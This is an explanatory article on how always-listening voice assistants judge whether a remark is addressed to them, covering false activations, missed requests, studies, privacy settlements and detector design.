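# How always-listening AI assistants should act when unsure they are being addressed

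## What it means for an assistant to be addressed

An always-listening assistant is an AI system, usually in a smart speaker, phone or wearable device, that keeps its microphone on so that people can use it by talking. Much of what the microphone picks up has nothing to do with the assistant. Before working out what a remark asks for, the assistant has to determine whether it was the *addressee*, the person or device the speaker meant the remark for. This is partly a question for speech engineering. It also belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, because an agent that follows instructions has to determine whether it has received one, and from whom.

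Suppose a family is in the kitchen in the early evening. Ruth is putting away the shopping, Karim is draining pasta, and their six-year-old daughter, Edie, is drawing at the table with the television on behind her. An assistant on a shelf can turn the lights on and off, send messages and buy things on the family's account. Ruth looks into a cupboard and says, "we should order more coffee".

She may be telling Karim, who does the weekly order, or talking to herself. She may want the assistant to buy a bag or only to add one to the shopping list. If so, she may have left out its name because it was answering Karim a moment ago. The same words could also have come from Edie, imitating her mother, or from an actor on the television.

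If Ruth was talking to Karim and the assistant buys the coffee, that is a *false activation*, which means an assistant starts recording, speaking or acting although nobody addressed it. If she was talking to the assistant and it does nothing, that is a *missed request*. She then has to repeat herself or, if she doesn't notice, goes without the coffee. A designer has to weigh the two errors against each other, because an assistant that never responded would avoid all false activations but miss every request.

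The purchase is possible with existing technology. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, buying by voice is on by default and a spoken confirmation code is optional. The Echo Dot that Amazon began shipping in October connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats, and a larger speaker in the same range has a camera that can recognise a box of cereal and help the owner reorder it (Amazon, 2026).

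### Four ways of calling an assistant

A button leaves the least doubt about whether an assistant is being addressed. On certain Fire tablets and in the Alexa app, a person presses it and then speaks. ChatGPT Voice also starts with a tap, but the tap opens a whole session, during which the assistant can't be sure that everything it hears is meant for it. Since July 2026 the feature has run on GPT‑Live, a *full-duplex model*, meaning a speech model that keeps listening while it speaks and so must continuously decide whether to talk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times per second whether to speak, go on listening, pause, interrupt, or use a tool. If Ruth had such a session open on a phone by the sink, the model would hear her remark about coffee.

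Advanced Voice Mode, the design that GPT‑Live replaced, waited for a silence and then answered. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) examines video of people using it at home while they played cards or read the newspaper, along with older recordings of museum visitors with a robot called Pepper. In both settings, people always risked setting off a reply, whatever they said and whoever they said it to. The paper calls this the "omnirelevance" of speech.

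OpenAI has since let the voice model itself decide when to speak. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the company removed the turn detector, a small separate model that guessed when the user had finished, from the audio path. OpenAI now also tests how the model reacts to background speech and to speech meant for another person, as described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (OpenAI, 2026).

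A *wake word* is a fixed word or phrase that switches an assistant from waiting to taking a request. Echo speakers respond to "Alexa", "Amazon", "Computer", "Echo" or "Ziggy", and Google's speakers respond to "Hey Google". According to Amazon, the Echo compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the chosen word. If they match, it starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful system checks for the word again and ends the stream if it doesn't find it. *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* (McClure, 2026) explains that such a device is "always listening" in the limited sense that it constantly listens for the wake word but does not constantly record.

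People dislike repeating the wake word, so makers added a follow-up window. The microphone stays open for a short time after an answer, and anyone can make a *follow-up request*, which is a further request without the wake word. Alexa got this feature in March 2018. MacRumors (2018) reported that the window lasted five seconds, with a blue ring lit throughout, and Digital Trends noted that owners had to switch the feature on. Amazon now switches it on when customers join Alexa+, the current version of the assistant, and tells them to say "Alexa" once and keep talking while the blue light shows. On some Echo models with a screen, a person can also interrupt without the wake word if the camera detects them facing the display.

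Google's equivalent for its Gemini for Home speakers keeps the microphone open for a few seconds while lights pulse on the device. In *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*, Google promises better "side-talk" detection, to tell commands from household chatter, and says that once a household enables the feature, it works for everyone present, including guests. Deciding from sound, words and context whether a speaker meant a remark for the assistant, with or without a wake word, is called *device-directed speech detection*. Google was still working on it in June, when an update made Gemini better at ignoring background speech during follow-ups, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*.

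Google also sells a longer conversational mode, Gemini Live. On a help page, Google describes Live as an informational dialogue and uses the phrase "take action" only for Continued Conversation. But Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that an upgrade, available to paying subscribers from late November, lets people set timers and control smart home devices during a Live chat. A stray remark that could once have drawn an unwanted answer may now also set a timer or control a device.

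So far, the devices that listen continuously without a wake word are mostly wearables and prototypes. Friend, a pendant, listens to its wearer all day and sends text messages about what is going on, as Dezeen reported in *Wearable Friend device aims to fight loneliness with AI companionship*. Amazon owns Bee, a clip-on or wrist device that can draft emails and create calendar invites, and which T3 called always-listening in *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'*. *LlamaPIE* (2025), a research system, whispers one to three words into the wearer's ear during a conversation when it predicts that they would help, and otherwise stays silent. For the home, OpenAI reportedly plans a movable speaker without a screen that would use sensors and personal data to act more on its own initiative. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026)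 gives 2027 as the likely release date. The speakers already in kitchens need a wake word to begin, but then do without one for some seconds or minutes.

### Talked to, talked about, overheard

Sociologists and psychologists analyzed the listener's role long before smart speakers existed. Erving Goffman argued in *Footing* (1979) that the usual picture of conversation, with one speaker and one hearer, is too crude. He called the people who officially belong to a conversation ratified participants. The speaker may address one of them and leave the others unaddressed. Everyone else within earshot is outside the conversation, whether they overhear by accident or listen on purpose.

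Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson argued in *Hearers and Speech Acts* (1982) that a speaker who makes a request in company performs two acts at once: she makes the request of her addressee, and she informs the other participants that she is making it. When Ruth asks Karim to order coffee in front of Edie, Edie learns of the request but isn't asked to do anything. An assistant that hears the exchange while its follow-up window is open is at best in Edie's position. It may properly know that somebody wants coffee, but it has no request to carry out.

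An assistant can also be talked about without being addressed. When Ruth tells Karim, "Alexa bought the wrong coffee last time", she uses the wake word and is talking about the assistant, but not to it. A detector that matches acoustic patterns responds to the name either way. She can also speak to the assistant without naming it, as people do in follow-up requests. The name is therefore good evidence that the assistant is being addressed, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

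Overhearers are also more likely than addressees to misunderstand what is said. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Clark had one person direct another in arranging a set of abstract figures while a third listened and tried to do the same. The overhearers made more mistakes, although they heard every word. Schober and Clark explained that the speaker and addressee build up their understanding together. The addressee can object or ask questions, and the speaker goes on only when satisfied that the addressee has followed, without checking whether the overhearer has. If the same holds for machines, an assistant that wrongly treats itself as the addressee is also more likely to misread what the speaker wants. For example, "more coffee" between Ruth and Karim may mean the decaffeinated kind his mother drinks, and neither of them needs to say so.

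In what follows, as in other writing on voice assistants, a *bystander* is a person within hearing who is not using the assistant and may not have agreed to let it hear them. A neighbour who drops in while Ruth is talking to the speaker is a bystander, even if Ruth and Karim set it up years ago and have stopped noticing it. Goffman and Clark used the word for any hearer outside the conversation, which would often include the silent assistant itself.

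### Why this is an alignment problem

An assistant can follow an instruction only if somebody gave one. An instruction is an act by one party towards another, so a sentence in the imperative isn't always an instruction. When the cook on television says "turn off the heat", he isn't instructing anyone in Ruth's kitchen. An assistant that switches off the hob in response has parsed the sentence correctly but isn't following an instruction.

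In typed chat, a person opens the program, writes in the box and presses send. These actions show that the message is for the system, so the software takes that for granted. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that standard chat formats put human input into a single "user" role, and that training then rewards the model for responding to that user. If such a system is given a transcript of the kitchen, it may treat Ruth, Karim, Edie and the television as one person who is speaking to it. The review lists treating a third party's speech as the user's own input among the known effects of designing for one user.

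Pressing a button or saying a wake word signals that the user is addressing the assistant, as pressing send does in a typed chat. Because this signal is separate from the request, the assistant can recognize it before understanding anything else. Continuous listening removes the signal, and a follow-up window suspends it for a few seconds. The assistant must then use Ruth's remark and its context to work out both whether she is speaking to it and what she wants.

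An assistant that hears a possible request has to infer three things: whether the speaker is addressing it, whether the speaker may direct it, and what the speaker wants. Any one of these can be unclear when the other two are clear. If Edie says "Alexa, buy a hundred bags of coffee", she is clearly addressing the assistant and it is clear what she wants, but she may not have the authority to order it. Chen and colleagues use the word *principal* for a user whose objectives and instructions an assistant is expected to represent or act upon; a household may have several, with different powers. If Ruth says "Alexa, we should order more coffee", she is addressing the assistant and the account is hers, but she might want a purchase, a reminder or an entry on the list. If she says "We should order more coffee" to Karim, her authority and what she wants may both be clear, but the assistant should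 not act because she isn't addressing it.

The doubts also compound. Write *A* for "she addressed the assistant", *B* for "she may direct it" and *C* for "it has understood what she wants". The probability that all three hold is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If the three probabilities are, to use made-up figures, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, their product is about 0.53. No single doubt looks alarming, but the assistant would be spending Ruth's money on roughly even odds that she wanted it to. Whether 0.53 is enough depends on the *action threshold*, the probability of being wanted above which acting should do more good than not acting. That threshold is surely lower for a lamp than for a purchase. *Confirmation* is an option between acting and staying silent, in which the assistant checks with the person before or during an action, by question, sound, light or announced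 delay.

Proactive assistants partly challenge the first premise. A good housemate who overhears that the coffee has run out may simply buy some, and nobody complains that they weren't asked. *LlamaPIE* works on the same principle, since its users want help they have not asked for. But an assistant that acts without an instruction still needs some other reason to think its help is welcome, and that depends partly on whether the speaker was already talking to somebody else. A whispered word that turns out to be useless does the wearer little harm, whereas an unrequested coffee order has to be paid for.

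Another objection is that this philosophical puzzle is only a fault in speech recognition. The objection has some merit. Amazon gives "Alex" as an example of a word that a device may mistake for "Alexa", and its servers run a second check to catch such errors. Better acoustic models should reduce these errors and, on this view, the puzzle should shrink too.

Amazon's other example, somebody saying "Alexa" on the radio or television, doesn't fit the diagnosis, because the device may have heard the word correctly and still be wrong to respond. Amazon also warns that after a person asks Alexa something, it may treat what they then say to someone else in the room as a follow-up request. That is a false activation, but not what Amazon calls a "false wake", because Alexa didn't mistake any sound for the wake word. Even a perfect transcript of Ruth's remark, "we should order more coffee", would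 not show whether she was facing Karim, the shelf or the cupboard.

The objection is right if "speech recognition" is widened to include who was speaking, in what tone, which way they were facing and what had just happened, but only because the term then covers finding the addressee. Progress in the narrower sense may even make matters worse. Rudaz and colleagues ask whether better voice capture has made the risk of an uncalled-for reply weigh more heavily on people. A good microphone picks up Ruth's remark, which a poor one would have lost under the noise of the television, and passes it to a system that can spend money.

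## How often assistants respond when nobody called them

The most detailed public counts of false activations date from 2020. Smart speakers then required a wake word before almost every request, so the counts cover sounds mistaken for a wake word but not remarks picked up in a follow-up window.

### 134 hours of television

Measuring how often assistants activate by mistake requires many hours of speech not meant for them. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of twelve Netflix series, just over a million words, to a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, four Amazon Echo Dots and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. One set of speakers stood in a sound-insulated cabinet in Boston and another, without the Invoke, in London. The researchers played all the material to each set twice.

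The team used a camera to detect the light that comes on when a speaker activates. They also checked the recording histories that Amazon and Google show to customers, and looked for bursts of outgoing network traffic. They discarded any activation that happened around the time the wake word appeared in the subtitles. The camera and the histories agreed in at least 96% of cases. The traffic method failed for the HomePod, whose background traffic was too heavy, so the main counts come from the camera.

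In Boston, the Invoke activated wrongly at 54 distinct points, a second-generation Echo Dot listening for "Echo" at 53, and the HomePod at 51. Over 134 hours, that is about 0.40 an hour for the first two and 0.38 for the HomePod. The highest rate for one device on one series was 0.95 an hour, from the same kind of Echo Dot during *Riverdale*, but that is only about ten activations in eleven hours. The project's web page lists this peak under the Google Home Mini and *The West Wing*, which doesn't match the paper's table.

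These rates look higher than a listener would have noticed, because an activation counted if it happened in either of the two plays, but the hourly rate divides by the length of one. If none of the Invoke's 54 activations had happened in both plays, they would be spread over 268 hours, or 0.20 an hour. The rate for a single play is therefore between 0.20 and 0.40, and probably nearer 0.20, because most of the activations did not recur. The team replayed the passages that had caused them, ten more times for most devices, and the typical activation appeared in fewer than a quarter of all plays. However, the team could not rule out that the camera had missed some activations, so it describes its results as a lower bound.

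People still cite a much higher figure. In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues posted preliminary results from 125 hours of television, with averages of 1.5 to 19 activations a day depending on the device, and *The Independent* put "up to 19 Times Per Day" in a headline. Dubois and colleagues replaced those results in July after improving their analysis. Even at 0.40 activations an hour, a speaker next to a television playing around the clock would activate fewer than ten times a day. With four hours of television in an evening, one of the worst devices would activate wrongly about once or twice.

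The median false activation lasted about four seconds or less, depending on the device. One in ten lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod, nine on the Google Home Mini and eight on the Echo Dot listening for "Echo". Ten seconds is long enough for one person to tell another what the doctor said. A few activations lasted up to 43 seconds, but each of those happened in only one run, and the team treated them as outliers.

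Some of the triggers sound like the wake words. "I'm sorry" set off "Hey Siri", "pickle" set off "Echo" and "going camping" set off "Computer". But when the researchers read the subtitles aloud, they often couldn't get the device to respond, so the actor's voice, the music and the room must have mattered too. The London speakers mostly activated less often than those in Boston, and rarely at the same points. For most of the Amazon devices, the two sites had no false activations in common. Different speech models or simply different cabinets might explain this.

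### What television leaves out

Television audio is good for comparing devices because every device hears the same thing. Researchers can also use it to find which phrases wake a device by mistake and how long the microphone then stays open. For a family that has the television on at dinner, it is one of the causes of these mistakes.

The experiment's rate is a poor guide to the rate in any particular home. A TV series has more dialogue per hour than most households, and it exposes the device to hundreds of voices instead of the same three or four. The smart speakers in the experiment had also just been factory reset, and a device that a family has used for years may behave differently. There was a hint of this months later, when the Echo Dots no longer reacted to some passages that had activated them before.

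Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested eleven smart speakers in conditions somewhat closer to those in a home. They used television, news broadcasts, read-aloud speech and 24 hours of recordings from real dinner parties, where four people cooked, ate and talked in a house. A loudspeaker played the audio about a metre from the devices, and light sensors registered each activation. The researchers then replayed the ten seconds around each activation ten times and kept only the activations that happened again. They also excluded any in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

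| Wake word | False activations in all 312 hours of English audio | Of these, in 24 hours of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" / "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 1 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 1 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 3 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 10 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 0 |
| "OK Google" / "Hey Google" | 23 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 1 |

The dinner parties produced about half as many false activations as an average day of the other material, which Schönherr and colleagues attribute to there being fewer words. Cortana, by far the worst on the other material, activated wrongly only once. But Google's speaker did so seven times, compared with an average of just over one in each of the other 24-hour samples. One day of dinner parties is too little to rank the devices, but it is enough to cast doubt on a ranking based on television.

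The results for Apple's HomePod also differed: it was among the three worst devices in the Boston study but the best of the English-language speakers in the study by Schönherr and colleagues. Part of the gap may arise because Schönherr and colleagues counted an activation only if it happened again on replay, and the HomePod's errors tended to be erratic. The same rule helps explain why they found most of Amazon's and Google's false activations fairly repeatable, while the Boston team found the opposite.

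The larger makers run a second check on their servers, which stopped some false activations before the assistant answered. It caught about half of the errors, depending on the wake word, and all but 8 of 197 for Cortana. An Echo still uploaded a second or two of sound when the server rejected an activation, and could upload ten seconds or more when the server accepted it. Both studies counted activations rather than the actions that followed, so neither gives a rate for unwanted purchases or lights switched off by mistake.

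### Newer evidence

A search found no independent count from ordinary homes in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether today's speakers do better. Their models are stronger, but follow-up windows create chances for error that the 2020 experiments didn't test.

Companies have better data and publish some of it in research papers. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper from Samsung, uses 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant that human annotators labelled as intended or unintended. The annotators judged 1,309 (36%) to be unintended. The researchers needed many unintended activations to test a method for detecting them, so the 36% is not an estimate of how often they happen in daily life.

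The same caution applies to *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of the stock replies a mobile assistant gives when it can't match what it heard to anything it can do. Unintended activations accounted for 70.56% of the distinct utterances behind those replies. Many were long fragments of background talk. But the dataset lists each utterance only once, however often it occurred, and leaves out everything the assistant handled successfully. *Reject or Not?* (2025), a paper on smart homes, gives a daily rate of 1.8 to 3.4 "false-rejection incidents" for leading assistants, but the figure is of little use because the paper attributes it to unnamed surveys and doesn't make clear whether the term means unwanted responses or ignored requests.

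In October 2026 an owner of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses also complained on Reddit that three pairs had captured ordinary conversations without the wake phrase "Hey Meta". Keverenge (2026), in *Some Ray-Ban Meta owners say their glasses are listening without being asked*, reported that the conversations appeared in the Meta AI app as audio and transcripts, although the owner had switched off the option to respond without the phrase. The owner blamed a recent firmware update, and several others described similar activations. Meta replied the same day that "this issue has been resolved", but did not explain what had gone wrong or how many people it had affected.

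Meta's answer suggests that the complaints are real, but they come from a handful of people. Keverenge's outlet, Android Authority, had not reproduced the fault and saw no evidence that it was widespread. The owner had proof because the app keeps a history. People who never check that history would have little evidence of the fault beyond a small light inside the frame.

### The recording settlements

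Two American class actions have put dollar amounts on false activations. In the case against Google, which began in July 2019, the plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who had neither said "Hey Google" nor pressed a button. They also alleged that Google used the recordings to improve its speech recognition and let outside contractors review some of them. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports a further allegation that the recordings were used for targeted advertising.

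A federal judge gave the $68 million Google Assistant privacy settlement final approval on 13 October 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each. People who claim only that the assistant recorded them or that contractors reviewed their recordings can expect about $2 to $10. As of 19 October, the court had not yet entered judgment, and the settlement money will not be paid out until it does.

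Apple's case is further along. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri switched on when nobody had called it and that Apple paid contractors to listen to the recordings. The judge approved a $95 million settlement on 16 October 2025, according to Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, an account by the plaintiffs' law firm. *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement* (Levine, 2026), published on a claims website, reports that 2.19 million claimants were paid about $8 a device, with payments going out in January 2026. A separate $250 million Apple settlement concerns delayed Siri features, not recordings (Revell, 2026, *Apple settlement could mean a payout for some iPhone owners*).

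Google and Apple both denied wrongdoing, and neither settlement is a finding of fault. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* states that the court had not decided who was right in the Google case. Apple settled to avoid the time and cost of a trial, according to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*.

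The number of claimants in Apple's case is consistent with false activations being a common experience, but it can't show how often they happen. The two million claimants had to attest that Siri had activated unintentionally during a private conversation, according to Consumer Reports. They stood to gain money by doing so, and one activation in more than ten years was enough to qualify.

### Why missed requests go uncounted

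Nobody in *Riverdale* was talking to the speaker in the television experiments, so the right response was always silence. Missed requests are harder to count, because the researcher has to know when somebody wanted the assistant, and hearing the wake word isn't enough to establish that. The word "computer" came up 60 times in the subtitles that Dubois and colleagues searched, and only 12 of those set off the device. Silence was correct the other 48 times, because the characters were talking about computers. But the device might also have missed a request from somebody at home who said the word in the same tone to call the assistant.

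Missed requests also leave little trace. Schönherr and colleagues examined the software of an older Echo and found that it gave each sound a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the wake word. Above 0.57, the light came on and the device started streaming. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it registered a near miss, showed no light and sent no audio. If Ruth calls "Alexa" over the noise of the tap and scores 0.5, the call won't appear in her recording history, and a camera pointed at the device won't show the light coming on. The experimenters also treated missed wake words as faults to fix. They played every wake word at intervals to check that the speakers were working, and rebooted the speakers if one failed to respond.

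A maker can find some of the missing cases by looking at what people do next. Saraswat and colleagues treat a command that somebody repeats or rephrases within a short time as a sign that the assistant wrongly ignored the first attempt. This method misses people who give up and do the task themselves. Their 3,667 cases also exclude calls that never woke the device, because each case begins with an activation.

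False activations also draw more public pressure than missed requests. The claims against Google included one under the federal Wiretap Act, while a class action over missed requests seems unlikely. Outsiders therefore have more reason to investigate false activations, and a maker's reputation for privacy depends on keeping them rare.

A device can lower its rate of false activations by missing more requests, so the counts should be read with that in mind. The old Echo lowered its threshold from 0.57 to 0.43 while it was playing music or in a call, presumably so that it could still detect its name over the noise, but a lower threshold also lets in more wrong sounds. "Hey Siri" did well in the table above, perhaps because the phrase is distinctive and Apple's detector is accurate. The detector may also be strict and ignore more people who do want it, which can't be checked without a count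 of missed requests.

### Whom the errors fall on

A missed request affects the person who made it, but a false activation can affect anyone within hearing. The Google settlement covers only account holders and the people who live with them, so a visiting neighbour without such an account gets nothing, even if the device recorded them.

Some people probably get more false activations than others. *Narcos* had the highest rate, 6.21 per 10,000 words of dialogue across all the devices in Boston, and many of these activations came during Spanish dialogue. Elsewhere, Dubois and colleagues heard heavy accents and low voices in a number of the errors. They suggest that people who don't speak English clearly, or who sit far from the device, may be at higher risk. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they listened to samples of the errors and did not run a controlled comparison of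 speakers.

Clear speech in another language can also set off an assistant by mistake. In experiments by Schönherr and colleagues, the Mandarin word *dàgē* ("big brother") often set off "Echo", and the German "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, could set off "Amazon". The choice of wake word is to blame for these errors, and it affects families who speak Mandarin at home. The same team compared women and men reading audiobooks and found no noteworthy difference. "Alexa" activated wrongly 31 times for the women and 33 times for the men.

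There is even less evidence about missed requests. At one setting, the comparison system that Saraswat and colleagues used wrongly rejected 20.95% of genuine requests that had a problem such as background noise, unclear pronunciation or a clipped recording. It rejected 6% of requests without such problems, though there were only 100 of those. These figures group regional accents with background noise, so it is unclear how much an accent alone raises the rejection rate.

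Together, these results suggest that the same person may get both more missed requests and more unwanted responses. For any one voice, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If a detector is bad at telling a person's calls from their ordinary talk, no threshold will work well for them. Suppose Karim's mother comes to stay and has an accent that the speaker handles poorly. It may ignore her when she asks for the radio, then respond while she is telling Karim about her sister. Google has let owners adjust the sensitivity of its speakers since April 2020. Raising it would help her get the radio on, but it would also cause more interruptions for everyone in the kitchen, including her.

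## How an assistant estimates whether a remark is meant for it

An assistant can reduce false activations and missed requests at the same time only with better evidence about each remark. It collects this evidence in stages because running a large model on every sound would be slow and expensive.

### From microphone to decision

Suppose Karim says, "Alexa, set a timer for the pasta". The smart speaker confirms the timer, and during the follow-up window Ruth says, "we should order more coffee". Karim's request starts at the first stage in the table below. Ruth's remark starts at the third because speech in the follow-up window needs no wake word. Makers differ in the details of these stages and sometimes in their order.

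| Stage | Receives | Passes on | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small wake-word detector | All sound from the microphone | The sound around a possible wake word | Nearly everything else |
| Larger wake-word check | That short stretch of sound | The request that follows | Similar-sounding words, such as "election" |
| Speech recogniser | The sound of a request or follow-up | Likely transcripts, with a score for each | Tone, loudness and direction, unless another part of the system keeps them |
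| Directedness detector | Transcripts, scores, sound and sometimes the previous request or a camera image | The remark, with a probability that it was for the assistant | Remarks that score too low |

The first stage has to be small because it never switches off. In 2017 Apple described how an iPhone listens for "Hey Siri". A low-power chip cuts the sound into frames of a hundredth of a second and feeds about twenty at a time to a small neural network. The network estimates how likely it is that the person is making each of about twenty speech sounds: those in "Hey Siri", plus silence and a class for all other speech. One matching sound means little, so the detector adds up the evidence over time:

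F(i,t) = max{ s(i) + F(i,t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1,t−1) } + q(i,t)

Here F(i,t) is the best score so far for having reached sound *i* of the phrase at time *t*, and q(i,t) measures how well the latest frames match that sound. s and m are penalties for staying on a sound and for moving to the next, based on how long people usually spend on each sound. A high score at the end of the phrase means the right sounds came in the right order at a plausible speed.

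If the score passes a threshold, the chip wakes the main processor, which repeats the analysis with a larger network. A score just below the threshold makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, so repeating the phrase is likely to work. Apple's servers then run the full speech recogniser on the opening words and cancel the activation if the person said something like "Hey Seriously". *Multi-Task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection* (Sigtia, Clark and colleagues) describes a similar two-stage design for smart speakers.

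According to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, the second check on the company's servers rejects words that sound like the wake word, and even the word "Alexa" itself when it is spoken in an Amazon commercial. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements* explains that if the check finds no mistake, the audio stream stays open until the user stops speaking or the service identifies what they want.

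The speech recogniser turns the sound into text and may produce several guesses. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the guesses for one remark include "turn it up a bit", "turn it up a bet" and "term it up a pit", each with a score for how badly it fits.

The directedness detector then estimates the probability that the speaker was addressing the assistant. Ruth's remark has no other check to pass. *SELMA* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline in which the same detector can also catch wake-word mistakes that got through the first two stages.

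Some designs run this check before speech recognition. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs on the device and decides within 150 milliseconds whether to pass the sound on. It passes nothing on when its confidence is below a set level. If it judged that Ruth was talking to Karim, no recogniser would transcribe what she said.

### What each cue is worth

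An assistant can often tell from wording alone whether a remark is meant for it, because people use each other's names and refer to things only the other person knows. *BEARING* (2026), a study of conversations among several people, found that a model given only the transcript identified the addressee about as well, within about a percentage point, as one that also had richer inputs. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) wrote 880 remarks with a clear addressee for simulated conversations between two people and an AI agent. Two of the three language models they tested classified about 99% of the remarks correctly. The third replied to 61.9% of those meant for the other person, including one that began "Fair enough, Robin".

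Wording alone doesn't show whom a remark is for when it would suit either listener, as with "We should order more coffee". Kim and colleagues give the examples "turn that on", "do it again" and "what did you say". Al-Ratrout and colleagues wrote 320 deliberately ambiguous remarks to test models. Without information about where the speaker was facing, the two better models were right only 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

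Tone can help with such remarks. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* compared how people talked to a smart speaker and to another person in a controlled experiment. Adults and children spoke to the device in longer, higher-pitched utterances. In *Modality Dropout for Multimodal Device Directed Speech Detection*, Krishna, Dharur and colleagues added features such as pitch to a detector that already used verbal cues. According to Kim and colleagues, this reduced its rate of wrongly accepted remarks by 8.4%. But these are average differences, and many people also slow down and raise their pitch for a small child, so Ruth might sound much the same talking to Edie as to the speaker.

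Recogniser confidence works as a cue because a clear, ordinary command is easier to transcribe than half a conversation from the next room. Confidence also depends on how accurately the recogniser transcribes a particular voice. *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* found that Alexa recognised fast speech less accurately. An assistant may therefore mistake a hurried request for background talk, or a television newsreader's clear speech for a request. If the recogniser handles Karim's mother's accent badly, this cue will make her real requests seem less likely to be meant for the assistant.

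When the wording of a remark is ambiguous, the assistant can often tell from the previous request whether the remark is meant for it. If someone has just said "play music", "turn it up a bit" is probably meant for the assistant. But people also go on discussing the same subject among themselves. If Karim asks the assistant what coffee costs and Ruth then tells him "we should order more", her remark follows naturally from his request even though she is speaking to him.

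The time since the last exchange is informative for a similar reason, but only for a while. Kim and colleagues cite work by Kong and colleagues on detecting whether someone is talking to the wearer of a camera. Using ten seconds of context instead of only the current utterance raised their accuracy score from 59.5% to 67.2%, but using more than fifteen seconds made it worse. But people also tend to comment on an answer to each other just after hearing it ("that can't be right").

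In Kim and colleagues' system, recent history mattered more than any other part they tested. With a camera, the system caught 93% of the remarks meant for the device, and 97% of the remarks it accepted were meant for the device. Removing the history stage cut F1, a score that combines those two figures, from 0.95 to 0.57. The team works for a company, Attention Labs, and tested the system on its own recordings. It chose them to include many remarks that are ambiguous without context, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary talk.

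Gaze seems the most natural cue to whom a speaker is addressing, but it can mislead an assistant when the speaker looks at someone else. Devices already use related signals. An Apple Watch, for example, listens for "Hey Siri" only after its wearer raises their wrist. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested how language models use gaze by adding a line to each prompt about where each person was looking. On ambiguous remarks where the speaker faced the intended addressee, one model's accuracy rose from 56% to 99.5%. Where the speaker faced somebody else, it fell from 55% to 9.2%. Warning the model that the cue could mislead helped only modestly.

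The second result doesn't count heavily against the model, because those remarks were deliberately worded to leave the addressee unclear, and a human listener might also have gone by where the person talking was facing. Across all 320 ambiguous remarks, the cue still raised the model's accuracy from about 56% to 66%, although it was wrong for more than a third of them. Relying on this cue is riskier in a kitchen, where people look at what their hands are doing. Ruth is facing the cupboard, and Karim can't look at the speaker while he drains the pasta. Real gaze estimates are also noisy. Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite an earlier test on video of three-person conversations in which adding estimated gaze lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

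### Two error rates

Researchers describe a detector's mistakes with two percentages. The *miss rate* is the share of remarks meant for the assistant that the detector ignores, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other remarks that it accepts. At some threshold the two rates are equal, and that value is the *equal error rate*. A detector with an equal error rate of 8% can be set so that it misses 8% of remarks meant for the assistant and accepts 8% of all others.

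The equal error rate lets researchers compare two detectors with one number. But it gives both kinds of error equal weight, which few makers would do, and a detector in a product can run at a very different threshold.

Apple's wake-word detector listens continuously, so Apple counts its false alarms per hour and its misses as a percentage of attempts. Apple notes that there is no equal error rate because these measures have different units. It tests for false alarms on thousands of hours of podcasts and other recordings to measure rates as low as one a week. To estimate misses, it samples sounds that scored just below the threshold on devices carried by its own staff. This partly solves the problem that missed requests otherwise go unrecorded, though Apple's employees may not sound like its customers.

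### Apple's detectors, 2024 and 2025

Amazon combined sound, text and signals from the speech recogniser in a neural network. Parts of that network ran in Alexa's Follow-Up Mode, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa, do I need to use your wake word?*. Apple's researchers later gave the same three kinds of evidence to GPT-2, an early language model small enough that it might run on a phone (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*).

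The system runs the sound through an audio model and averages the output over the whole remark. A small network converts that average into a form GPT-2 can process as if it were a word. Another small network does the same for four signals from the speech recogniser, including its average confidence. GPT-2 receives both converted inputs, followed by the transcript, and the team trained it to answer whether the speaker was addressing the device. The score is the probability GPT-2 assigns to "yes".

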